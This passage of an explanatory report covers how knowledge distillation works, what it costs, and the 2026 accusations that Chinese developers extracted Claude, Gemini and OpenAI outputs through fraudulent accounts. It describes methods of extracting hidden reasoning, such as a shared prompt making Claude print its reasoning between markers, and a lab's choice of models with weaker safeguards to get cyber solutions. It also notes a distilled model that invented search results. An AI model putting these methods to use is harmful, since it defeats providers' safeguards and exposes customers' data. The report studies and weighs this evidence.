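pᵢ = exp(vᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/T)

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i, qᵢ is the student's, exp is the exponential function, Σⱼ sums over every token j in the vocabulary, and T is the temperature. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's ordinary probabilities, and a higher T makes them more even. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) points out that trained networks tend to put nearly all the probability on one answer. Raising T makes the smaller probabilities large enough to learn from.

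Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher's scores are 5 for Canberra, 2 for Sydney and 0 for Melbourne. At T = 1 the probabilities are 94.7%, 4.7% and 0.6%. At T = 4 they are 57%, 27% and 16%, so the student gets a much clearer signal that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne.

Training then reduces the difference between the two sets of probabilities. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

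D(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

It is zero when the student matches the teacher exactly, and it grows when the student gives too little probability to tokens that the teacher favours. If the developers also know the correct token, c, they can add an ordinary penalty for missing it:

L = a · T² · D(p‖q) + (1 − a) · (−log q_c)

L is the loss that training tries to lower, and a, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. q_c is the student's probability for the correct token at T = 1. The factor T² offsets the effect of a high temperature, which weakens the corrections from the first term by about that factor. Hinton and colleagues wrote the first term as a cross-entropy, which differs from D only by an amount that does not depend on the student. They generally got the best results with much more weight on the teacher than on the correct labels.

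Their experiment with handwritten digits shows how much information the probabilities contain. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one made 146 after ordinary training. When the researchers trained the smaller network to also match the large one's probabilities, at T = 20, it made 74. They then removed every example of the digit 3 from the smaller network's training data. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they corrected one number, which set how readily it answered "3".

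Brenta can't use this loss, because Calder's API returns the word "Canberra" and none of the probabilities. It has to make do with the teacher's text, and trains Plover to maximise

Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ Σₜ log q_w(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

In this formula, x is a prompt, y is the teacher's answer to it, yₜ is the t-th token of that answer, and w is the student's weights. q_w(…) is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token after reading the prompt and the answer so far. The outer sum runs over all the stored pairs of prompts and answers. This is the same penalty as in pretraining, −log p, applied to Osprey's answers instead of text from the internet.

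The simpler objective still moves the student in the right direction. Averaged over many answers sampled from the teacher at T = 1, the penalty equals H(p) + D(p‖q), where p and q now describe whole answers. H(p) measures how unpredictable the teacher is, and training the student cannot change it, so lowering the penalty means lowering the divergence. But the student now has to infer the teacher's probabilities from samples. In the example above, it would see "Melbourne" about once in 160 answers. (Text has one practical advantage: it works when the two models split words into different tokens, whereas their probabilities would not line up.)

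When a student model trains on a teacher's text, part of the training also goes into matching the teacher's wording, because the teacher often phrases things in ways the student would be unlikely to produce. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) trains small models to use websites with a method meant to reduce this problem by keeping the teacher's guidance close to the student's own way of writing.

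### Why reasoning is worth more than answers

A bare answer such as "108" gives the student a token or two to learn from and doesn't show how the teacher reached it. A reasoning trace for the same problem may run to thousands of tokens. It shows which step came first, where the teacher checked its work and how it recovered from a mistake. The student can then write out similar steps instead of producing the final number in one go.

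Even a summary of a model's reasoning can be useful training material. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained student models on the summaries that commercial frontier models return. The students improved more than trivially, even when every example had equal weight instead of the most useful ones counting more.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* tests how much more a student model learns from a teacher model's full reasoning than from what a customer normally sees. Researchers trained copies of the same pretrained student on the teacher's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. Some students saw the teacher's exact reasoning, while others saw the final response, a summary of the reasoning and the use of tools. According to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the students with exact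 reasoning usually did better after fine-tuning. After a further round of training, they stayed ahead only at the largest amount of computing tested, and the other students did better with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* specifies that the further training was reinforcement learning and that the computing was what the student could use to answer.

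OpenAI has an interest in showing that its hidden reasoning needs protection, and the mixed result only partly supports that. The result suggests that reinforcement learning can make up for some of what a summary leaves out.

### The teacher as grader and task writer

A teacher can grade the student's attempts without supplying any text for it to imitate. Reinforcement learning needs a grader, and for many tasks a good one is hard to build. CNAS contrasts checking that 1 + 2 = 3, which any program can do, with judging whether someone has converted an entire codebase to another programming language without breaking it. Brenta could have Plover attempt such a conversion several times, send the attempts to Osprey for scoring, and train Plover to make the high-scoring attempts more likely.

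Hiding Osprey's reasoning does little to prevent this, because Brenta needs only the verdict. The student also learns from its own attempts, written in its own style. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude this way, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

A teacher can also write the practice tasks. A useful task is one that the student sometimes solves and sometimes fails, with an answer or test that a program can check. Writing thousands of them by hand is slow and takes experts. Osprey could write a damaged program together with the tests that a repaired version must pass. CNAS lists data cleaning as another use, in which the teacher removes duplicates and faulty reasoning from training data that Brenta already owns. Plover might then benefit a good deal from Osprey while containing almost none of its wording.

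### What ten million answers cost

The following estimate assumes that Brenta sends Osprey ten million prompts of 500 tokens each and receives answers of 1,500 tokens each. It assumes Calder charges $5 per million prompt tokens and $25 per million answer tokens, which were Anthropic's list prices for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Prices differ between models, and the bill changes in proportion.

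| Purchase | Tokens sent | Tokens written | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten million exchanges of 2,000 tokens | 5 billion | 15 billion | $400,000 |
| The same, with 6,000 tokens of hidden reasoning per answer | 5 billion | 75 billion | $1.9 million |
| A body of text as large as a pretraining set | Few | 10 trillion | $250 million |

The second row matters because providers commonly charge for reasoning they don't show. Real exchanges can also be much longer than 2,000 tokens. CNAS cites an outside estimate of the text collected in a set of alleged campaigns, which works out to roughly 9,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. At the average price in the first row, ten million exchanges of that length would cost about $2 million to $5 million.

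Training Plover on the answers costs even less. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each token of training text. Training a student with 72 billion weights on 20 billion tokens would then take 8.6 × 10²¹ operations, or about 2,700 hours on one Nvidia B200 chip at 40% of its peak speed. At an assumed rental price of $4 an hour, one pass through the data would cost around $11,000.

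CNAS says experiments on the scale of a frontier training run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars today, and Epoch AI projects a cost above $1 billion by 2027. The $400,000 bill is 0.13% of the cost of a $300 million run.

That comparison makes distillation look better than it is, because the $300 million produces a complete model, while the $400,000 buys only 20 billion tokens. That is about three times as many as Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for the supervised fine-tuning of its R1 reasoning model, but a fraction of one percent of what pretraining takes. As the last row of the table shows, buying enough text from Osprey to pretrain a model would cost nearly as much as the frontier run. Distillation is cheap for the later stages of training if Brenta already has a good base model or can download one with open weights. The $400,000 also excludes staff costs, failed experiments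 and whatever Brenta pays intermediaries for access.

### What students have learned in experiments

In 2023 Gudibande and colleagues found that small imitators of ChatGPT learned its style but little of its ability. Their largest set of training text had 150 million tokens, less than a hundredth of the amount in the costed example, and most of it was general conversation. Using a larger base model steadily improved the results, while adding more ChatGPT text hardly helped. Developers have since started from much stronger base models and used far more text, much of it step-by-step reasoning on problems with checkable answers. Their later successes are therefore what we would expect from the 2023 findings.

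The Shanghai study is an early example. Huang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Math-72B, an Alibaba model with 72 billion weights that was already strong in mathematics, and trained it on tens of thousands of samples. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) explains that OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, so the researchers prompted o1 to expand on it. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, their model solved 13 and OpenAI's o1-preview solved 12.

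That result got a lot of attention, but it is weaker than it sounds. The margin is a single problem. The student's teacher, o1-mini, solved 21 problems, well ahead of the student's 13. The paper's results table also omits the base model's score before training, so readers can't tell how much o1-mini's text contributed to the student's score.

The same researchers ran a separate experiment that does include a baseline. They selected about 5,000 of the distilled mathematics answers that contained reflection and self-correction. They translated these into Chinese with GPT-4o mini, which gave them 10,750 examples in two languages. They then trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, on the examples and tested it on other subjects.

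| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions in English (SimpleQA) | 10.6 | 10.4 |
| Short factual questions in Chinese (Chinese SimpleQA) | 47.1 | 45.8 |
| General factual questions in Chinese (ChineseFactEval) | 69.1 | 62.7 |
| Factual questions with a misleading premise | 89.7 | 92.7 |
| Open-ended requests from Auto-J, scored by experts | 81.6 | 88.0 |
| Open-ended requests from LIMA, scored by experts | 77.2 | 87.2 |

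The student had picked up a habit of working through a question and checking it, which helped when the question contained a false assumption. But it had no new facts, and its longer reasoning gave it more room for error. It sometimes wrote as if it had used a search engine and made up the results. Its largest gains were on requests that three experts scored by judgement, and its losses were on questions with a definite answer. This is uncomfortably close to the pattern of 2023, although experts should be harder to impress than crowd workers.

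The gains have been clearer in mathematics. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Because DeepSeek owned the powerful model, it could use reasoning that an outside company might never see.

Even when a model improves a lot by learning from a teacher, less of the gain may come from the teacher than it appears. A model can often improve by training on its own correct answers, a method called self-distillation. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained American open-weight models for financial reasoning. A model that learned from a stronger Chinese teacher improved, but a model that learned from its own outputs reached the same score.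 The result suits the researchers' employer, CTGT, which sells AI systems to financial firms and would rather not depend on foreign teachers. Still, training a model on its own outputs is a useful control that most claims about distillation lack.

Self-distillation works only if the student can already solve some of the problems. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* kept an outside teacher because a student with four billion weights usually could not complete realistic tasks on websites.

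*Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measures the difference. While training on long tasks in five domains, small student models could consult a stronger model that returned only text. The students then learned from those consultations through a form of self-distillation, in which a model given extra information supplies the target for its own training. This partly works around the lack of probabilities from the API. Tested without the adviser, students trained with the full method succeeded in 59.8% of tasks, compared with 52.1% for students that learned from their own verified successes instead. Students trained with the adviser and ordinary reinforcement learning, but without the distillation step, succeeded in only 47.5%, so access to good advice did not produce a lasting skill by itself.

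The students also improved on software tests outside the training domains. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the student with four billion weights gained 4.9 percentage points and the one with nine billion gained 9.9. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, they gained 5.3 and 4.4 points, respectively.

The teacher with the best overall score may not produce the best student. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) trained students of 0.6 billion weights to summarise and classify articles, using two teachers of the same size, a reasoning model and an ordinary chat model. The reasoning model's students wrote better summaries, while the chat model's students did no better than the untrained base. A much larger third teacher, with 120 billion weights, produced the best classifier, which scored 66.3 against 55.3 and 57.8 for the others. But on short articles, only 36% of the summaries by the larger teacher's student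 were faithful to the source, compared with 74% for the chat model's students. The test had just 93 articles, 22 of them short, so the exact figures are uncertain.

A student model's ability limits what it can learn from any teacher. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) measured how often students could successfully complete a partial reasoning trace. The rate was 71% for a student with 0.6 billion weights, 85% with 1.7 billion and 92% with four billion. Matching the teacher more closely brought less extra benefit to the larger students because they could already finish most of the problems. This suggests that a strong developer gains most from a teacher on tasks near the limit of its own model's ability.

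### What does not transfer, and why reinforcement learning still takes chips

Answers convey only what the prompts bring out. Plover won't learn facts that no one asked Osprey about, and it will see little of any subject on which Osprey refuses to help. Its own size and design also limit what it can do. *D-Skill* (2026) compared a teacher's and a student's attempts at the same tasks and had a capable model write down the difference as instructions for the student. The instructions improved the student's planning, checking and tool use without changing its weights, but they could not give it deeper calculation or better perception.

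Long tasks pose a further problem for training on text. Osprey's answers show what to do in situations that Osprey reached, but Plover will make mistakes that lead to other situations. If Plover has a 1% chance of leaving Osprey's path at each step, it will stay on that path through a 100-step task in about 37% of attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰). In the rest, it has to recover from a position that its training data may not cover. To learn how to recover, it needs practice on its own attempts.

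Such practice is reinforcement learning, and it uses a great deal of computing because many attempts fail. American developers now use more than half of their computing for techniques related to it, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times. If s is the probability that a model solves a task on one try, it needs 1/s tries on average to get one success. At s = 0.001 and 20,000 tokens per try, each success takes an average of 20 million tokens. If the model tries such a task 64 times, there is a 94% chance that every try fails, leaving no successful attempt to reward.

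Distillation helps by raising s before practice begins. If training on Osprey's successful solutions lifts Plover from s = 0.001 to s = 0.1, a success takes about ten tries, and the chance that all 64 tries fail drops to about 0.1%. Brenta has skipped the most wasteful part of the learning, which Calder has already done. CNAS describes a similar cycle. In its account, a model that starts reinforcement learning from a higher level can learn from harder problems, and developers can use the results to train the next model.

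Brenta can pay Calder to grade Plover's tries, but Plover still has to write them itself, on chips that Brenta owns or rents. A single round of 64 tries at each of 100,000 tasks, with 20,000 tokens per try, comes to 128 billion tokens, more than six times the text in the costed example. As Plover improves, its old tries become less useful and it has to produce new ones. The Frontier Model Forum says more generally that a student's capabilities depend partly on how many outputs its developer obtains and partly on the computing available to train it.

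DeepSeek ran into this limit, though American companies accuse it of distilling their models. Uren reports that the company tried and failed to train V4 on Huawei's chips, delayed the release significantly and returned to Nvidia's. A Chinese technology blogger attributed V4's lack of image and sound features to shortages of computing power and cash.

A distilled model can surpass its teacher if it goes on to practise by itself, because the grader rewards any correct solution, including one the teacher never found. Huang and colleagues therefore go too far in arguing that it never can. But a company that concentrates on collecting answers may not build the tasks, graders and computing systems that such practice requires. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, reportedly told his staff in July that the company would not use distillation to improve its models, because a company that did so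 could at best keep closing the gap and would struggle to take the lead. He acknowledged that the decision was causing ByteDance to fall behind.

No public experiment has measured any of this in frontier models. CNAS says one would require training the same Chinese model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled text and once without. Outsiders have neither the base model nor its training data, and the distilled text is spread across several American providers. Most student models in the controlled studies of 2026 have fewer than ten billion weights, so their gains can't simply be scaled up to a model like Kimi K3. The providers have records of who sent the prompts, how many they sent and which skills they asked for.

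## What companies and Chinese documents record of the extraction campaigns

American developers began publishing parts of these records in February 2026. Before then, the public had little more than suspicion. OpenAI said in January 2025 that DeepSeek might have used its data without permission to train a rival model, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model, the Taipei Times (2026) reports.

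In his written testimony to Congress, Mahmood stated as fact that DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack to create R1. He cited a paper in which the company described using external data to improve the model. But external data can come from many places, so that description alone doesn't show that DeepSeek used OpenAI's answers.

### The disclosures of February 2026

OpenAI gave more detail on 12 February 2026, in a memo to the US House of Representatives' select committee on China. The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* quotes its claim that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, using intermediaries that hid where the requests came from. OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers automatically for distillation. These claims are more specific than those of 2025 because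 they concern the conduct of a company's staff. In the quoted passages, OpenAI doesn't explain how it linked the accounts to the employees or say how many answers it thinks they collected. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

*OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, presents the allegations as a sign that China relies on distillation to get around US chip controls. A memo about one company is limited evidence for such a broad claim.

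Google Cloud's account, published the same day, describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts instructing Gemini to keep its "thinking" in the language of the user's question. Google inferred from the breadth of the questions that someone was trying to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the model's internal reasoning.

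TechBriefly's *Google Gemini targeted by massive distillation attack to clone AI logic* (2026) reports that Google attributed most extraction attempts to private firms or researchers seeking a competitive advantage, and that a spokesperson said the attempts appeared to come from around the world. Google did not blame China, but Mahmood listed it among the companies that had accused Chinese developers.

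Anthropic's disclosure followed on 23 February and was the first to give a count for each company. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million, and DeepSeek for just over 150,000, or about 1%.

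The companies also sought different things from Claude. MiniMax concentrated on coding and using software tools, and Moonshot added data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning and write out reasoning that could have led to a finished response. It also asked for "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. A company that sells a chatbot in China has its own reasons to want such data, so these requests are not evidence that the government ordered anyone to copy Claude.

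Anthropic based its attributions on network addresses, the infrastructure behind the requests, and metadata such as each request's time and account. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own systems. Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched metadata from the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it checked the timing against the company's public product plans.

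A match to a named employee is strong evidence if Anthropic read its records correctly. A match in timing is weaker, because AI companies release models so often, and Anthropic used it only as confirmation. Anthropic also reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. This suggests an organised operation, although ordinary customers also switch quickly to new models.

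Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so developers there buy it from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. To count a campaign, Anthropic has to decide which requests from a shared account belong to which customer. It looks for large numbers of nearly identical prompts, spread over many accounts and aimed at the same narrow skill.

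In the February post, Anthropic also defends export controls on advanced chips against people who had concluded from China's rapid progress that the controls don't work. It argues that this progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The counts show that requests took place, but they can't show how much the requests contributed to any company's progress.

### Alibaba and the shared prompt

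Anthropic first named Alibaba in a letter sent to two US senators on 10 June. According to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Anthropic said operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. In the letter, it also asked Congress to penalise the companies responsible and close loopholes in the chip controls. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

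*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quoted Tian Feng, a Chinese expert formerly at the AI company SenseTime. Tian responded that distillation was common throughout the industry and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Less than three months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime of distillation as well.

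In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese developers of distillation since February. It attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, and calls this the largest distillation attack it has measured. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

Alibaba targeted the chain of thought of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Its software added the same instruction to every request, telling Claude to write its reasoning between text markers before the final answer. A program could then separate the reasoning from the answer and save both for supervised fine-tuning. Anthropic says Alibaba used the results in Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, and that it also used Claude directly in its research, for example to help develop training environments and study model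 architecture.

The shared instruction is the best evidence Anthropic gives that the accounts were connected. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that it allowed Anthropic to attribute the activity to a single coordinated effort. Thousands of unconnected customers might all ask Claude to show its reasoning, but they would be unlikely to use identical words.

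However, an identical instruction points to one piece of software, not to who runs it. A reseller could add the same text for several customers, and Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic must have had further evidence to name Alibaba. The report rates its confidence as "high" but explains the basis less fully than the February post did. Alibaba's research requests may have helped identify it, since engineers who ask for help with internal software often reveal whose it is.

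Anthropic also does not explain how the June and September figures fit together. The two periods overlap, so adding the totals would count some exchanges twice. The June figure works out to about 640,000 exchanges a day. If that figure was complete, the remaining 122 million or more exchanges must have fallen between 6 June and the end of July, at over two million a day. Either the traffic more than tripled after Anthropic complained to the Senate, or Anthropic later found earlier exchanges it had missed. The account numbers are also hard to reconcile. Anthropic counted almost 25,000 accounts in June, but in September it described two main pools and put the first at nearly 5,000.

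### Customer conversations sent to Claude

Anthropic also alleges that Chinese companies passed their own customers' requests to Claude. In the invented example, this would mean that a customer asks Plover a question and Brenta secretly forwards it to Osprey. Brenta then shows the customer Osprey's answer as if it were Plover's and keeps a copy for training. Brenta gets realistic questions without having to invent them, and the customer may well get a better answer.

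Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in one ten-day period, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. It says Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges and also found a way to recover Claude's hidden reasoning. Anthropic attributes over 23 million exchanges to the company between May and July. Asianet Newsable's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Reportedly Face China Scrutiny Over Anthropic Claims* describes all 23 million as forwarded customer requests, but Anthropic gives that figure for all of Moonshot's distillation. Its only count of forwarded requests is the 300,000 from the ten-day period.

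According to Anthropic, DeepSeek was more selective. It identified customers who used its models through outside coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code, and forwarded requests from some of them. Anthropic attributes over 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, or around 860,000 a day, more than three times Moonshot's average.

The forwarded requests exposed the customers' secrets to Anthropic. One came from an IT operator working with data from an agency associated with Russia's defence ministry and included working passwords for a government database. Others came from engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese city's police. According to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat research, said such conduct by an American company would be "a large privacy scandal".

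In the most widely reported case, a Kimi user uploaded surveillance records about one person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The records came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some outside facilities of China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Anthropic judged that the user was "likely" affiliated with the PLA and believed that Kimi was doing the analysis.

If Anthropic is right, Moonshot has at least one customer with military ties, and that customer trusted it with sensitive material. The request says nothing about who decided to copy Claude. The user wanted an analysis of camera footage and, as far as Anthropic can tell, did not know that Claude was involved. A military office that uses a company's product does not thereby direct the company's engineering. The case even counts somewhat against the idea that the military ordered the forwarding, because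 it would have had every reason to keep its own footage away from an American company. (One part of a government can still order something without telling another.)

The Chinese government's reported response also suggests that the forwarding came as a surprise. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* cites people familiar with the matter who say that the country's internet regulator is investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot. The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks* reports that officials interviewed executives and staff at the companies' offices, out of concern that military, police and corporate data had reached the United States. The regulator had first summoned all seven companies that Anthropic named.

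Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, points out that Alibaba's much larger campaign is not the focus of the investigation. This could mean that Beijing tolerates distillation and objects only to leaks. It could equally be because the regulator's job includes data security and Anthropic did not accuse Alibaba of forwarding customers' requests.

### Graders, free trials and second-hand transcripts

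The other campaigns in the September report were smaller but more varied. Z.ai, which Anthropic calls by its Chinese name, Zhipu, used 273 fraudulent accounts over ten days to collect and clean up reasoning from Opus 4.8. Anthropic attributes over 3.4 million exchanges across 17 days in June and July to Z.ai. The company also had Claude judge other models' answers, filter training data and write practice tasks with solutions and tests.

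Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to distil cyber skills from American models. Its researchers turned public lists of software flaws into practice problems and tried to get solutions from Anthropic's Fable, whose safeguards made the answers less useful. They then switched to a leading model from another American company and used Opus 4.6 mainly as a grader. Anthropic says they chose these two models because they thought those models had weaker safeguards than Fable. Anthropic describes no other attempt to distil Fable, although a White House adviser had accused Moonshot of distilling it.

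Anthropic also says in the same report that a student model can gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities from general reasoning, even when the collected exchanges contain little on those subjects. It cites its own research but gives no figures. Z.ai's staff evidently didn't think general reasoning was enough, since they went to such trouble to collect cyber solutions.

Xiaomi saved its own customers' conversations with its MiMo models and later ran them through Claude to produce training data. As far as Anthropic could tell, it did not show Claude's answers to those customers. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of one model to collect developers' conversations, because most of the requests to Claude began as the trial was ending. The timing fits that suspicion, but companies often run free trials just to attract customers.

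SenseTime reportedly bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors. Anthropic says MiniMax used a shell company with no obvious link to it to set up a reseller that offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that the reseller's purpose is to collect exchanges for training. A reseller could also exist to make money, so the choice of models is suggestive at best. Resale makes campaigns harder to measure because Anthropic sees the original customer's request but not the later sale of the transcript.

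| Disclosure | Company accused | Main target | Volume and period | Stated basis for attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI memo, 12 February 2026 | DeepSeek | Model outputs for distillation | No count in the quoted passages | Accounts associated with employees |
| Google Cloud, February 2026 | None named | Gemini's reasoning outside English | Over 100,000 prompts | None given |
| Anthropic, 23 February 2026 | DeepSeek | Reasoning, grading | Over 150,000 exchanges | Metadata traced to researchers |
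| Anthropic, 23 February 2026 | Moonshot | Tool use, coding, vision | Over 3.4 million | Metadata matched to senior staff |
| Anthropic, 23 February 2026 | MiniMax | Coding, tool use | Over 13 million | Metadata, infrastructure, timing |
| Anthropic letter, 10 June 2026 | Alibaba | Reasoning, software engineering | Over 28.8 million, 22 April to 5 June | Operators "affiliated" with Alibaba |
| Anthropic, 10 September 2026 | Alibaba | Chain of thought | Over 151 million, May to July | Shared prompt; "high confidence" |
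| Anthropic, 10 September 2026 | Moonshot | Chain of thought, customer exchanges | Over 23 million, May to July | "High confidence" |
| Anthropic, 10 September 2026 | DeepSeek | Chain of thought, customer exchanges | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July | "High confidence" |
| Anthropic, 10 September 2026 | Z.ai | Chain of thought, grading, cyber skills | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | "High confidence" |
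| Anthropic, 10 September 2026 | Xiaomi | Answers to saved customer sessions | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April | "High confidence" |
| Anthropic, 10 September 2026 | SenseTime, MiniMax | Resold or relayed transcripts | No count given | "High confidence" |

### What the counts measure

These numbers measure traffic and are a poor guide to how much a student model learned. An exchange can be a one-line grade or a long programming session. Most of the exchanges Anthropic attributes to Z.ai were for cleaning up text that Z.ai had already collected. One developer used over 12,000 requests just to test ways of extracting Claude's reasoning, and the vast majority failed. Many of the successful answers would also have been duplicates or mistakes that engineers later threw out.

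A small collection can be more useful than a large one if the prompts are well chosen. The Shanghai researchers described earlier measured gains on several tests from 10,750 examples. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February account might therefore have helped the company a great deal or not at all.

Outsiders can't check the counts either, because Anthropic has not published the logs. It says it shares technical indicators with other developers, cloud providers and authorities. For a dating-app fraud, the same September report lists internet domains and a network address that other investigators can look up, but it lists none for the distillation campaigns. Anthropic may have good reasons to withhold this evidence, since logs contain customers' private data and details could help resellers avoid detection. Still, readers have to trust the attributions of a company that competes with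 the accused and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

The accused companies have said very little. According to NDTV Profit, Moonshot declined to comment on the September report, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to a request made outside business hours. Their silence is weak evidence, because an innocent company might also avoid a public dispute while sanctions are under discussion and its own regulator is asking questions.

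The Chinese government has given the fullest reply. On 9 September, the day before Anthropic's report, the Commerce Ministry answered similar accusations from US agencies. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a common and neutral technique, and said some American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models. A foreign ministry spokeswoman credited China's progress to "self-reliance", according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*.

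Distillation is common, as the Commerce Ministry says, but Anthropic's complaint is about false accounts and unauthorised access, which a defence of the technique does not address. The comparison with American companies is also imperfect, because the spokesperson described the Chinese models in question as open to foreign enterprises, and nobody needs a false account to use a model that its developer has published for download.

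Critics have a stronger case when they accuse Anthropic itself of a double standard. Music Business Worldwide reports that music publishers are suing the company, alleging that it copied song lyrics without a licence to train Claude, and that one claim covers more than 20,000 songs and seeks over $3 billion. Anthropic argues that this was fair use. The lawsuits affect how much sympathy the company deserves, but not whether its logs are accurate.

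### What Chinese documents show openly

Chinese records provide some evidence that doesn't depend on American companies' logs. A Reuters review in November 2026 covered at least 300 of these records, including papers, patents, company disclosures and job notices. Most are the authors' own accounts of their work, and others can read many of them.

The papers openly name the American models that supplied training data, as in the Shanghai project that used o1's answers. In April 2025, according to NDTV, Alibaba researchers described using two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, to write training examples in foreign languages. They refined and scored the answers, then used them to train smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan, a food-delivery company, described having GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems.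 They used the plans to train a smaller model to organise such work.

The Alibaba paper shows that the company's researchers were training Qwen models on an American model's answers a year before Anthropic accused them of doing so on a vast scale. This makes the accusation more plausible. But the paper concerns a different provider, older models and smaller student models, and it is not evidence of false accounts or of 151 million exchanges. Alibaba, Meituan and the university did not respond to Reuters.

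The other records suggest that distillation has become an ordinary industrial activity. NDTV reports that Chinese companies have developed software to automate the process, while specialist workers prepare the training material. None of this is illegal in itself, but OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic forbids training competing systems without permission. A published paper may not show whether a project broke those terms, because that depends on what the researchers built and what the provider had allowed.

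Chinese government documents also encourage distillation, but for a different purpose. In January 2026 eight Chinese agencies published policies on AI in manufacturing, including guidance that supports training, fine-tuning and distilling models for industrial use. Shanghai and Shenzhen have encouraged techniques that reduce the need for computing power. A factory that wants a cheap model to inspect parts could follow this guidance by distilling a Chinese model. None of the documents contains an instruction to distil American models, and they don't show whether officials knew how companies such as Alibaba were getting their data.

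Chinese developers seem unsure what their government will accept. One person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that developers had asked the industry ministry in recent months how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its answers. The ministry did not respond to a request for comment.

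## What governments say they know and how strong the evidence is

Between April and September 2026, the US government set out its case against Chinese AI developers in a White House memorandum, a diplomatic cable and a joint advisory from three security agencies. It first accused unnamed "foreign entities" and later named six companies and the models they allegedly trained. The government has published very little of its evidence, so readers have to judge the claims by their wording, by how well they fit the companies' disclosures, and by whether the details are possible.

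### Three documents and a post on X

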